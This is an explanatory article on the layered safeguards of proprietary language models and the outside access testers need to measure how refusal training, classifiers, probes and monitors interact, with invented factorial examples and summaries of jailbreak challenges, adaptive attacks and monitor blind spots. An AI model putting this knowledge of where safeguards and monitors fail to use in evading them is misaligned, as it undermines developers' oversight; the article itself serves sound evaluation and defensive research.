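# Testing the layered safeguards of proprietary AI models: why outsiders are kept out, and what access would show how the layers interact

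## What a proprietary safety stack contains and what outsiders see

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to large language models, programs that generate text and computer code and can operate other software on a user's behalf. The models are proprietary, so each company keeps its model on its own servers, and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface (API). A model that can repair a hospital's network can also help someone break into it, so the companies add protections. They build some into the model during training, run others as separate programs that scan requests and answers, and apply the rest to customers' accounts. Together, the protections for one deployed model form its safety stack, and each one is a safeguard.

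Developers stack safeguards because they expect any single one to fail sometimes, especially against jailbreaks, which are prompts that draw out help the model's training should prevent. But customers see one product that either helps or doesn't. How much outsiders can learn about the separate safeguards depends on what the developer publishes and what the interface returns.

### One request on its way through

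Suppose a security engineer asks a model for code that proves a known flaw in her company's server software is exploitable. Defenders often write such code to decide which flaws to fix first, but an intruder would find it useful too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with its flagship model in September, describes most of the safeguards that her request would meet.

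Data filtering and refusal training take place before a user types anything. Data filtering removes material from the text on which the developer trains the model. OpenAI says little about this step, mentioning only a filtering pipeline and one purpose, reducing personal information. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down prohibited requests or answer them in a harmless way. OpenAI keeps the biology part of this training separate from the training of its scanning programs to "decorrelate" them, so that a request that gets past one is less likely to get past the other. It also trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that it can switch on for accounts it considers risky.

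The model receives the engineer's message after a system prompt, a set of standing instructions written by the developer or a business customer. A system prompt can narrow what the model will discuss without changing the model itself.

Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless, scan the exchange as it happens. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, describes classifiers that are themselves language models and can block both inputs and outputs. OpenAI uses two tiers. Fast classifiers pick out conversations that touch on cybersecurity or on biology and chemistry, and a flag from any of them sends the conversation to a slower model, the "safety reasoner". This model places the answer in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the category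 is high-risk. The engineer's request would presumably trip the first tier. It is harder to guess whether the second would block it, because OpenAI gives examples from the taxonomy, such as chained exploit development, but not the full taxonomy.

While the model writes, probes that OpenAI calls activation classifiers examine the numerical activity inside the network rather than the words. In higher-risk uses, a suspicious pattern pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The text then resumes or stops for good. Because activity patterns differ between models, OpenAI trains and tunes new probes for each one.

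If the engineer lets the model run tools by itself, another monitor examines the model's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before and between actions). This monitor looks for the model exceeding its instructions, not for the user misusing it. It runs while the model works, and OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before it intervenes. OpenAI does not apply it to Astra in the Chat Completions API. In another API, it can raise alerts about some requests but cannot link them together or pause the conversation. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI posted two days before the release, explains that users of ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex may get to review a paused action, whereas a task sent through the API stops.

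Some safeguards may review an exchange after the user has received an answer. Anthropic's 2025 plan includes offline classifiers, which can be more powerful than real-time ones because no user is waiting for them to finish. In a newer layer, the model itself writes a short safety assessment after each response, which the user never sees. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, these assessments on Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement between two safeguards, so they don't show what both missed.

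The last layer is account enforcement. OpenAI can add monitoring, move an account to a more restrictive setting, prompt the user to apply for a vetted-access programme, or suspend or ban the account.

### Blocking, shaping and follow-up

Blocking safeguards, such as classifiers and probes, pass or stop an answer without changing its wording. Shaping safeguards, such as data filtering, refusal training and the system prompt, change what the model generates. Follow-up safeguards, such as offline review and account enforcement, act on the user later. To measure one safeguard's contribution by removing it, a developer can switch off a blocking safeguard and keep the same model, but removing refusal training requires a different version of the model.

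These categories overlap in real stacks. An account that offline review has marked as risky can face Astra's stricter refusal boundary the next day, so a follow-up safeguard then acts as a shaping one. As a result, two accounts can get different answers to the same prompt.

Anthropic's fallback system makes them even harder to tell apart. The company sells its strongest model under two names, Claude Fable for general use and Claude Mythos, which has looser safeguards, for vetted customers. Fable's classifiers block exploit generation and most biology research, and an older model then replies instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If a classifier interrupts a streamed answer, the second model continues from the partial text, but if the reply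 is not streamed, it starts without that text, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*.

### What the developers publish

Both companies acknowledge publishing a reduced version. OpenAI describes the safeguards chapter of its card as a public summary of an internal report, and Anthropic released its 2025 report with redactions. OpenAI gives general readers even less detail. Its *Safety overview* (2026), a short page from launch day, covers refusal training and the monitor for unauthorised actions but leaves out the misuse classifiers and the account bans.

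Developers mostly describe their thresholds with adjectives. OpenAI set those of its misalignment monitor to be "conservative". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while the company works on its classifiers' false alarms. The numbers developers publish tend to be ratios. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cybersecurity blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. The overall drop could be from 2% of requests to 0.9%, or from 20% to 9%. Anthropic adds that the safeguards are as robust as before, but outsiders would need to test the classifiers to check this.

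One of the more informative documents is a pricing rule. To discourage people from probing its safeguards at scale, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers refuse before any output, but only in categories where it measures few false positives. Those categories include biology but not cybersecurity. This suggests that harmless security work triggers the classifiers more often, which fits the company's own warnings. Biologists might be surprised that their field is listed, though. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that triggered a fallback at the June launch "sometimes comically" broad. These observations could both hold if Anthropic counts many of those blocks as correct under a broad policy.

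OpenAI lists its layers as model refusals, then system-level classifiers, then offline detection and the disruption of threats. This order reflects the sequence of headings more than how the layers connect. OpenAI's description of the two-tier monitor does not specify whether the fast tier scores a prompt before the model starts generating a response.

Exemption programmes for trusted customers are public, and OpenAI also publishes their effect. On requests like the engineer's, for code that demonstrates a flaw, Astra completes 2.4% under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the company's tier for vetted defenders. OpenAI still monitors these customers, and Astra completes only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests. The figures show that the safeguards affect ordinary users' requests, but not how much of the effect comes from the model's refusals and how much from the monitor's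 blocks.

Anthropic's version of the exemption is Mythos, which the company's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes as the same model as Fable but with different safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic said that when vetting customers for an exemption it examined the organisation's legitimacy, compliance with Anthropic's policies and information security.

The stack also depends on customers' data arrangements. Fable initially required 30 days of data retention, thezvi noted. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) then announced a system that stores data for misuse detection in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Until that system is ready, eligible customers get Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention, which presumably leaves less data for offline review of their traffic.

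Published test results go out of date quickly in these conditions. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a public challenge with eight prohibited questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours. The classifiers deployed to protect customers were smaller than the ones tested and were designed to produce fewer false positives, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust than the results imply.

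### Why a refusal is ambiguous

Anthropic gives programmers more help interpreting a refusal than most users get. Its documentation for streamed responses distinguishes between classifier stops, failed input checks and refusals that the model writes itself, and it labels most handoffs between models.

| What happened on Anthropic's servers | What the customer's program receives |
|---|---|
| The model declined | An ordinary text answer |
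| The input failed a validation check | An error code |
| A classifier stopped the request before any output | A successful response with no text, a refusal marker and a policy category, which can be empty |
| A classifier stopped the answer partway | The refusal marker after some text |
| A second model answered after a classifier stop | That model's answer, its name and a marker at the handoff |
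| A later turn went straight to the second model | That model's answer and its name, with no handoff marker |

The behavior in the last row occurs because Anthropic stores for about an hour which model served a conversation and sends later turns directly to that model. An outsider who doesn't notice the model's name could mistake Opus 4.8's caution for Fable's.

Even a careful outsider learns only about the safeguard that acted first. If a classifier stops the engineer's request before any output, nobody sees whether the model would have declined anyway. If the model declines, there is no harmful answer to test the output classifier on. The category label names a policy area, such as cyber, but doesn't include the classifier's score or its distance from the threshold.

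Evaluators' scores can also combine the effects of several components. When Fable 5 refuses a request, Inspect, the testing software from UK AISI, the British government body that tests frontier models, can send it to Opus 4.8. A score from such a run reflects both models and the classifier that switched between them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests for biological risks, found that Astra's safeguarded configuration refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. OpenAI notes that the refusals include both full blocks and answers that a jury of models judged to be refusals in substance. On OpenAI's own test of severe biology requests, the model alone scored 0.998 for safety. The two results probably differ because the requests and grading were different, and a reader cannot trace the gap to a particular safeguard.

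The safeguard that was hardest to notice did not refuse requests. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, it had a safeguard against customers using it to build rival frontier models. According to the original description, which a reader quoted on Hacker News' *System Card* page, this measure would limit Claude's effectiveness on such requests and "will not be visible to the user". A machine-learning engineer who got a poor answer could not have told whether the model was deliberately limited or just weak. Anthropic changed the description two days after release, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, and wrote there that the revised safeguard triggers a fallback to an Opus model, as its other classifiers do. Tests run in those first two days were therefore of a different stack.

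### Degrees of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes outside testing in terms borrowed from computer security. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and sees outputs, but cannot separate the input and output filters from the rest of the system. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as some of the network's internal activity or the probabilities behind each word. White-box access is full access, including the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the ability to train the model further. The paper uses "outside-the-box" access for documents, data and internal test results.

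These terms mainly grade how deeply a tester can see into the model. Separability, meaning how far a tester can observe or query each safeguard apart from the others, is a different property, and a tester can have much of one with little of the other. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists querying a model with its classifiers disabled as a use of black-box access. A tester doing this sees nothing inside the network but can query the model with one safeguard removed. OpenAI uses "grey-box" for the access it gave to outside red-teamers (testers who play the attacker) before Astra's release. They received feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the stack, which ordinary customers don't get, but OpenAI's description mentions no access to the model's activations.

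Evaluators also use a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. OpenAI gave SecureBio one for Astra so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Some of the safety training may remain, as Anthropic describes the variant it used for Opus 5.5 as having "reduced safety training". A helpful-only model can also serve as a baseline for measuring how much a jailbreak degrades the model's answers. In Anthropic's 2025 challenge, participants' jailbroken answers were less detailed on average than the helpful-only model's on seven of the eight questions. On question six, the participants' answers scored 6.0 and the helpful-only model's scored 9.6. Anthropic thinks much of the difference arose because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed.

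## Why measuring interactions requires switching safeguards on and off

An outsider who attacks a finished product gets one number, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a specified attack. To learn what a single safeguard contributes to that number, a tester has to perform an ablation, which means removing the safeguard, keeping the rest of the stack fixed and measuring again.

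An ablation measures a safeguard's effect only while all the others are on. An interaction is the difference between the safeguards' combined effect and what their separate effects would predict, so measuring it also requires testing each safeguard alone and testing with none. A factorial design tests the combinations of safeguards switched on and off. The smallest has two safeguards and four combinations, or "arms", the term for groups in a clinical trial.

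### Two stacks that look the same from outside

In this invented example, a tester sends harmful requests to a model with refusal training and an output classifier, and records the share that get a harmful answer in each arm. The table gives the results for two such stacks.

| Safeguards switched on | First stack | Second stack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Refusal training only | 0.20 | 0.08 |
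| Output classifier only | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In the first stack, refusal training alone cuts harmful answers to a quarter of the unprotected rate (0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25), and the classifier alone cuts them to an eighth (0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125). If the two worked independently, the classifier would let through an eighth of whatever got past the refusal training. The pair would then leak 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.025. It actually leaks 0.08, or 3.2 times the prediction. The same result comes from one formula:

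interaction = (both × none) / (refusal only × classifier only) = (0.08 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.10) = 3.2

A value of 1 means the pair leaks as much as predicted if the two safeguards act independently. A value above 1 means it leaks more than predicted, and a value below 1 means it leaks less. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) gives this formula for patients who receive both of two treatments, only one, or neither.

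The most likely reason for the excess is overlap, meaning that most requests that get past the classifier also get past refusal training. Out of 100 requests, an unprotected model would give 80 harmful answers, and refusal training alone prevents 60 of them. With the classifier running, only 10 harmful answers remain, and adding refusal training prevents just 2 of those. But the same four numbers could arise if one safeguard weakened the other. For instance, refusal training might make the model's harmful answers vaguer and so harder for the classifier to recognise. A tester would have to read the answers to tell which explanation is right.

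In the second stack, the classifier does nothing and the formula gives exactly 1. Customers of either stack would see a rate of 0.08, but the classifier is worth keeping only in the first. Removing it would raise the first stack's rate to 0.20 and leave the second's unchanged. If someone found a reliable way around the refusal training, the rate would rise only to 0.10 in the first stack but return to 0.80 in the second.

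An outsider who sees only 0.08 cannot tell which stack is in use, and sending more prompts only makes that estimate more precise. If every classifier stop carried a visible marker, like the one Anthropic returns to programmers, the outsider could tell this pair apart, because the second stack's classifier never stops anything harmful. The outsider would still lack the two middle rows of the table.

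### Ratios, differences and a change of sign

The formula above compares ratios. A tester could instead compare differences by adding up how much each safeguard lowers the rate. In the first stack, refusal training lowers it by 0.60 and the classifier by 0.70, so the predicted rate for the pair is 0.80 − 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.50. A rate can't be negative, so adding makes little sense for safeguards this strong.

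For weaker safeguards both predictions are possible, but they can disagree about the direction of the interaction. Suppose each of two filters, used alone, cuts the rate from 0.80 to 0.60. Adding their effects predicts 0.40 for the pair, and multiplying them predicts 0.45. If the measured rate is 0.42, the pair does worse than the additive prediction but better than the multiplicative one. From the same data, one tester could report that the filters interfere with each other and another that they reinforce each other.

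Medical statisticians have dealt with this problem for a long time. Walter and Belo note that the absence of an interaction on one scale implies an interaction on another. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states the condition more carefully: if both factors affect the outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one scale. (The second stack escapes because its classifier has no effect at all.)

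*Annual Research Review*, a survey of research on developmental disorders, favours a multiplicative scale where risks act at successive stages and an additive scale where the concern is public health. The same distinction seems to apply to safeguards. A harmful request has to get past them in succession, so ratios suit a study of how they work together, while differences are better for estimating how many harmful answers reach the public. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors* reports that guidelines suggest giving both, and readers can calculate both if a tester publishes all four rates.

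### How many combinations to run

Each extra safeguard doubles the number of on/off combinations, so seven safeguards have 2⁷ = 128. Seven is a realistic number, since Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) built a stack of that size around two small models with public weights in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*

A tester interested only in single safeguards and pairs needs far fewer arms, 29 in total: one with no safeguards on, seven with one on and 21 with two on. These 29 don't include the full stack that customers use. The tester could instead start from the full stack and switch off one or two safeguards at a time, which also takes 29 arms. That would measure how each pair behaves while the other five safeguards are running, which may differ from how it behaves alone.

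The common method that requires the least testing is the leave-one-out test, which compares the full stack with versions that each lack one safeguard. Testing seven safeguards this way takes eight arms. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) describes a plan of this kind for AI agents in business software. Testers switch off permission filtering, validation and user confirmation one at a time. They leave a fourth layer on throughout because it is in the part of the system that stores data, which the software switches don't control.

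Leave-one-out tests undervalue safeguards that back each other up. In the first invented stack, such a test would show refusal training removing two percentage points, although it removes 60 on its own. Two identical filters would each score zero, and a developer who removed both on that evidence would lose all the protection they provided. With two safeguards, the test omits only one of the four arms, the one with both switched off, but the interaction can't be calculated without it.

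Published evaluations rarely go further than this. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) examined 19 layered defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. The developers of 16 measured the layers by removing or isolating them, but only one group tested every combination of layers.

A fractional factorial design reduces the number of runs by testing only a chosen subset of the combinations. With three safeguards, for example, a tester can use four runs instead of eight. The tester sets the first two safeguards in all four possible ways and turns the third on only when the first two are both on or both off. Each safeguard is then on in half the runs. But if the rate is lower when the third is on, the cause could be the third safeguard or an interaction between the first two. The tester cannot tell which from these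 four runs, however many prompts each one includes.

Larger designs mix up less. NIST's *Fractional factorial design specifications and design resolution*, from the handbook of the American standards agency, lists the options for seven factors:

| Runs for seven safeguards | What the design cannot separate |
|---|---|
| 8 | A single safeguard's effect from the interaction of a pair |
| 16 or 32 | One pair's interaction from another pair's |
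| 64 | Only effects that involve larger groups of safeguards |

So a tester who wants to measure every pair's interaction separately still needs 64 of the 128 runs. Grömping's *Creating clear designs* gives the same figure for regular designs, assuming that interactions among three or more factors are negligible. A tester who cares about only a few pairs can use fewer runs. In NIST's example with eight factors and 32 runs, the 13 pairs that include either of two chosen factors can each be measured separately from every other pair. Refusal training and the output classifier could be those two factors.

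The assumption about larger groups needs care with safeguards. If seven safeguards worked independently, their effects would multiply, and an analysis based on differences between rates would find interactions among groups of every size. Taking logarithms of the rates turns the multiplication into addition and removes these spurious interactions. But zero has no logarithm, so this method can't be applied directly to the many zero rates that a good stack of safeguards produces.

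### How many prompts to send

The number of prompts can matter more than the number of arms. Suppose the tester in the invented example sends 100 independent prompts to each arm of the first stack. The variance of the logarithm of a rate p, measured on n prompts, is approximately (1 − p) / (np). The sum over the four arms is (0.25 + 4 + 9 + 11.5) / 100, which gives a standard error of about 0.50. The logarithm of 3.2 is 1.16, so the 95% interval for the interaction runs from about 1.2 to 8.5. The tester could conclude that the pair leaks more than predicted, but not whether the excess is slight or large.

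And this is a large interaction. If the true value were 1.5, the tester would need roughly 1,900 prompts per arm for the usual 80% chance of detecting it. Most of the uncertainty comes from the best-protected arms, because they have the fewest failures. An arm that fails once in a thousand prompts has about a 37% chance of showing no failures in 1,000 attempts. The tester would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, and about 16,000 to bring that arm's own standard error down to 0.25.

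Clinical trials have the same difficulty. Walter and Belo write that factorial trials are often too small to detect interactions, and they cite a review of 44 such trials in which 82% used the design mainly to reduce the number of participants needed. They also show that when the effects of two treatments multiply without interacting, the better the first treatment works, the harder it is to detect the effect of the second. A strong classifier likewise makes the effect of refusal training harder to detect, because it leaves few failures to count. Alotaibi and Ahmed addressed this by also running their stack without its strongest layer.

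A full factorial experiment recovers some precision because each arm contributes to many comparisons. With 128 arms, every pair of safeguards appears in 32 separate sets of four arms. Averaging over the sets reduces the error, provided the pair behaves similarly whichever other safeguards are on.

The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, but collections of attacks contain many near-copies. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş grouped similar prompts together, their 25,000 prompts formed 21,807 groups. The results of automated attacks also vary from run to run. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly on a model with no safeguards and found that the lists of successes from any two runs had an average correlation of only 0.62. On their second model, two runs supported a conclusion about which safeguards fail together, but a third run overturned it. When they submitted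 the same answer twice to the program that graded whether answers were harmful, the verdicts differed about 5% of the time.

### When one safeguard hides another

Masking, in which the first safeguard to act hides the effect of later ones, also distorts measurement. If an input filter stops 98 of 100 harmful requests, the output classifier can act on only two. Those two are unusual because they got past the filter, so they are a poor guide to how the classifier would have handled the other 98.

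Verdict logging avoids masking. The developer records what every safeguard would have decided about each test request, without letting any of them block it. The tester can then calculate the result for any combination of safeguards, because a request gets through only if every safeguard in that combination would have allowed it. For seven safeguards that only block, one pass through the prompts replaces testing all 128 combinations separately. This would be safer in a closed test environment than on live traffic, because the model has to write an answer for the output classifier to judge even when an input filter would have blocked the request.

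One experiment by Alotaibi and Ahmed comes close to this. They ran each of their seven safeguards separately on the same 800 prompts, all generated by automated attacks. A guard model, a separate language model that judges prompts and answers, blocked 786. Two of the others blocked none. If the guard model had come first in a live stack, only 14 prompts would have reached the other six, far too few to show how little some of them block.

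Two of the seven safeguards produced no verdict to record. One was a system prompt that encourages refusals, and the other gave the model several altered copies of each request and took a majority vote. Both change what the model generates, so the tester has to run the model with them on and again with them off. Testing each safeguard separately cannot replace these runs, because the full stack refused 23 of 100 harmless prompts that no single safeguard had refused.

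Logging each safeguard's verdict can still save most of the test runs when some safeguards block and others change the text. With five that block and two that change the text, a tester could run the model in each of the four on/off settings of those two and log the verdicts of the other five each time. Four passes would then cover all 128 combinations, as long as the five only block. Anthropic's classifiers don't always meet that condition, because they can trigger a fallback to an older model, whose answer the tester would also have to generate and grade. Account enforcement doesn't meet it either, since it changes how the stack treats a user's later requests.

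An attacker who adapts is a bigger obstacle. A verdict log describes a fixed set of prompts, while a real attacker who gets blocked will try something else. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- whether two safeguards are vulnerable on the same harmful topics, when the attacker tailors prompts to each one;
- whether they fail on the same prompt;
- how often an attacker gets through the assembled stack.

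A verdict log measures the second. Neither of the first two reliably predicts the third, because an attacker facing the whole stack needs a single prompt that gets past every safeguard, and some safeguards alter what the later ones receive. The choice of attack can also reverse a verdict. One of the seven, a filter that looks for improbable text, blocked every prompt from one type of attack and none from another. To measure an interaction under adaptive attack, a tester therefore has to be able to switch safeguards on and off and repeat the attack against each combination.

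### What "off" means

Even with switches, the tester has to decide what happens to the requests that a missing safeguard would have checked. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş show how much this choice can matter with BARBICAN, a gateway from their own research group that screens the actions an AI agent tries to take with outside tools. Its early stages settle the clear cases and forward the borderline ones to a small classifier. In a test on 25,000 prompts, switching off that classifier changed 674 decisions if the gateway treated the forwarded requests as allowed. It changed 135 if they stayed unresolved, in which case the gateway blocks most of them by default, and 12 if the gateway followed its own procedure for a failed classifier.

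They recommend a second test, substitution, in which the tester leaves the classifier in place but overwrites its answer with a constant, either always "harmless" or always "malicious". This keeps the routing and the default rules intact, so it isolates the effect of the answers. In BARBICAN, the answers could affect at most 152 decisions, and all 152 were attacks, so even a perfect classifier in that position would have made no more correct decisions than one that always answered "malicious". None of the 19 defences in their survey had been tested this way.

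BARBICAN is an extreme case. About 97% of the requests that reached its classifier were attacks, and the group's own generator had written most of the test prompts. The group also simulated a second system from public classifiers, in which attacks made up about half of the forwarded requests. Deletion and substitution gave results of similar size in that system. The danger is greatest where the early stages forward almost only attacks, or where a "harmless" verdict rarely leads to a release.

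OpenAI's two-tier monitor is structured similarly. A tester who asked OpenAI to switch off the safety reasoner would need to know what then happens to conversations the fast tier flags. If they go through, every block the reasoner would have made counts as its contribution. If they are stopped, removing the reasoner makes the stack stricter.

The closest substitute for switching off refusal training is a helpful-only model. It is imperfect because some safety training may remain in the model, and because the other safeguards may work differently with a different model.

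Results from other model swaps suggest that this effect could be large. When Alotaibi and Ahmed moved their stack to a second model and retrained the probes for it, one probe's block rate on a class of attacks rose from 0 to 49%, while the filters that examine only the prompt scored the same on both models. In *NRT-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents in simulated control rooms, the same guardrails lowered attack success by up to 16.7 percentage points with one model and raised it by 9.8 with another. Two versions of one model are probably more alike than two unrelated models, so the shift may well be smaller, but a tester would have to measure it.

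The output classifier has a similar problem. A helpful-only model tends to answer a harmful request plainly and in full. A jailbroken production model may give a patchier answer, as the participants' results in Anthropic's 2025 challenge suggest, and that could be harder to classify. Suppose the classifier's rate of 0.10 in the first invented stack was measured on a helpful-only model's answers, and would have been 0.20 on answers like the production model's. The prediction for the pair would then be 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the interaction would be 1.6 instead of 3.2.

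## Which access each kind of study needs

Counting how often a product fails requires an account and a list of prompts. Filling in the other three rows of the two-safeguard table requires a developer who is willing to switch safeguards off. Some studies need versions of the model that the developer may never have trained. Two published schemes help sort these demands. Charnock and colleagues grade how much access an outside evaluator gets overall. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) grade how well someone can distinguish the components of a safety pipeline.

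### Access levels for outside evaluators

Charnock and colleagues designed their scheme for dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure how much harm a model could help someone do. They consider separately the model access, information and time that a developer can give, then combine them into three access levels. AL1 is black-box access with "minimal information", AL2 is grey-box access, and AL3 is white-box access with "comprehensive information". Each level includes everything in the levels below it. They think developers could easily provide AL2, but wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

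Safeguards appear in several of their lists:

| What the tester gets | How the scheme grades it | Level that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| A way to turn the input and output classifiers off | Black-box access | AL1 |
| A helpful-only model | Black-box access | AL1 |
| The classifiers' responses to prompts and answers | Grey-box access | AL2 |
| Direct access to the classifiers, apart from the model | White-box access | AL3 |
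| The filters' design and measured performance | Substantial information | AL1 |
| The filters' thresholds | Substantial information | AL3 |

The last two rows don't fit the labels. The filters' design and performance are graded "substantial", the middle of three grades of information, yet they are included in AL1, which is supposed to provide only minimal information. Charnock and colleagues justify this with the European Union's code of practice, under which evaluators are expected to assess whether safeguards work. A list of safeguards wouldn't be enough for that. The thresholds have the same middle grade but aren't included until AL3. A developer and a tester who agree on "AL1" or "AL2" would be wise to write down the individual items too.

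AL1 gives a tester enough access to measure the interaction between refusal training and the classifiers, subject to the earlier caveats about what a helpful-only model really removes. It provides a helpful-only model and a classifier switch, so the tester can run the four arms needed: the production model and the helpful-only model, each with and without classifiers. But because one switch controls all the classifiers, the tester can only study them as a single safeguard. The AL1 entry also covers only input and output classifiers, so a stack like Astra's would keep its activation probes and its monitor for AI agents running throughout.

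### Separability and opacity

McKenzie and colleagues classify access along two axes. They write about attackers, but the definitions work equally well for testers. Separability has three grades:

- **separable:** the person can run each component alone on any input and see what it returns;
- **semi-separable:** the person has to send every request through the whole pipeline, but can tell which component stopped it;
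- **inseparable:** the person sees only the joint result.

Opacity concerns how much of each component a tester can see. With black-box access, the tester sees only a classifier's "accept" or "reject" and the model's text. White-box access also provides the numbers behind those results and the gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change those numbers.

By these definitions, the refusal markers in Anthropic's API make its stack semi-separable. Someone who sees the same generic message for every refusal has inseparable access. OpenAI offers a moderation classifier as a separate service, so outsiders have separable access to that classifier, though it may not be one that protects Astra.

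The two schemes use the same words differently. McKenzie and colleagues treat a classifier's numerical score as white-box information, while Charnock and colleagues discuss scores under AL2, their grey-box level. The separability axis also has no exact place for a tester who can turn off the output classifier but can't run it alone, because that access falls between semi-separable and separable.

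### Switches and weights

Suppose two testers want to study a stack of seven safeguards. The developer gives one the model's weights and the right to inspect and retrain it. The other can only send prompts, read the answers, and switch each safeguard on or off.

The tester with the weights has much deeper access to the model. She can look for dangerous knowledge that does not appear in ordinary use and study how the model represents a harmful request. But she cannot run any arm in which a classifier is on, because the classifiers are separate programs and the model's weights contain nothing about them. Her colleague with the switches cannot see inside the network but can run all 128 combinations.

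So deeper access to a model is not necessarily more useful for studying how its safeguards interact. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) arranges testing techniques on a single scale from black-box to white-box access. At one level, called "de facto white-box", a tester can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. This scale suits questions about what a model knows or how it reasons, but a developer could grant everything at that level and still withhold access to the classifiers.

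Deeper access does help explain an interaction once someone has measured it. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, gave seven monitors 647 harmful requests, each worded in three ways from indirect to blunt. Four monitors read the request's text, and three read the activity inside the protected model, Google's Gemma. Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. He then drew eight answers from Gemma for every request and compared how often each monitor flagged the requests Gemma refused and the ones it answered. On the indirect wordings, a guard model called Llama Guard 3 mostly flagged requests that Gemma would have refused anyway. It flagged 26% of the refused requests and only 4% of the answered ones.

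Measuring that overlap takes a score from each monitor and an answer from the model. Even for a monitor that reads the model's activity, an outside tester would need only the score, which a developer can record without revealing the activity. Finding the cause took the ability to change a model's internal activity, which switches alone don't provide. Karne suspected that the monitors and the model both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. He tested this on another guard model, Qwen3Guard, by shifting its internal activity in the direction associated with blunter wording while leaving the text unchanged. The share of answered requests that it flagged rose from 26% to 100%.

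Deeper access can also change the measurement, because a tester who sees more can often use a stronger attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed used an automated attack that compared candidate prompts by the model's next-word probabilities. Testers without those probabilities, which are an AL2 item, would have to use a different attack and might find that the layers interact differently.

### From question to access

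The table gives the least access that would answer each question, and the closest item in Charnock and colleagues' levels.

| Question | Minimum access | Closest item in AL1 to AL3 |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the whole stack fail, or refuse harmless requests? | Queries to a frozen version | AL1 |
| Which safeguard acted on a request? | A label on each response | AL2 |
| Do the blocking safeguards catch the same requests? | Verdict logging with scores, and the model's own answers | AL2, with thresholds in AL3 |
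| How do safeguards that alter the answer interact? | A separate switch for each | AL1, in part |
| How do training methods interact? | Matched versions of the model, trained with and without each method | AL1, in part |
| What do account enforcement and human review add? | Test accounts, logs and records of the review process | None |

#### Failures and false refusals of the whole stack

Measuring refusals of harmless prompts is the only study here that testers can nearly do with ordinary customer access. They also need a version that doesn't change during the study and a large enough allowance of requests. They have to test the safeguards together, because the full stack can refuse harmless prompts that no single safeguard refuses.

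A false-refusal rate also depends heavily on which harmless prompts the tester picks. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each adjustable safeguard to block 1% of a collection of 805 general instructions, and found that this rate did not hold for other collections. An outsider can use a fixed set of harmless prompts to compare two versions of a stack. To learn how often real customers get false refusals, the outsider would need a sample of real traffic, or the developer would have to run the test on that traffic and report the result.

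#### Which safeguard acted

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) shows the value of recording which layer stopped a request. The study places an external filter, Jev, in front of a language model and records one of four outcomes for each request: the filter blocked the prompt, the model refused, the filter blocked the answer, or the user got an answer. In one configuration, the filter blocked 24 harmless prompts and the model refused three others. Without that record, a customer would have seen 27 refusals and might well have attributed them all to the model.

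The label doesn't show whether the model would also have refused those 24 prompts. In a run without the filter, the researchers recorded three refusals of harmless prompts, so the model alone would probably have answered nearly all of the 24. One of those three was a scoring error. A program that looks for refusal phrases had counted a harmless answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal. Although a developer can label a classifier's decision with certainty, someone still has to judge whether an ordinary text answer is a refusal.

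#### Overlap between blocking safeguards

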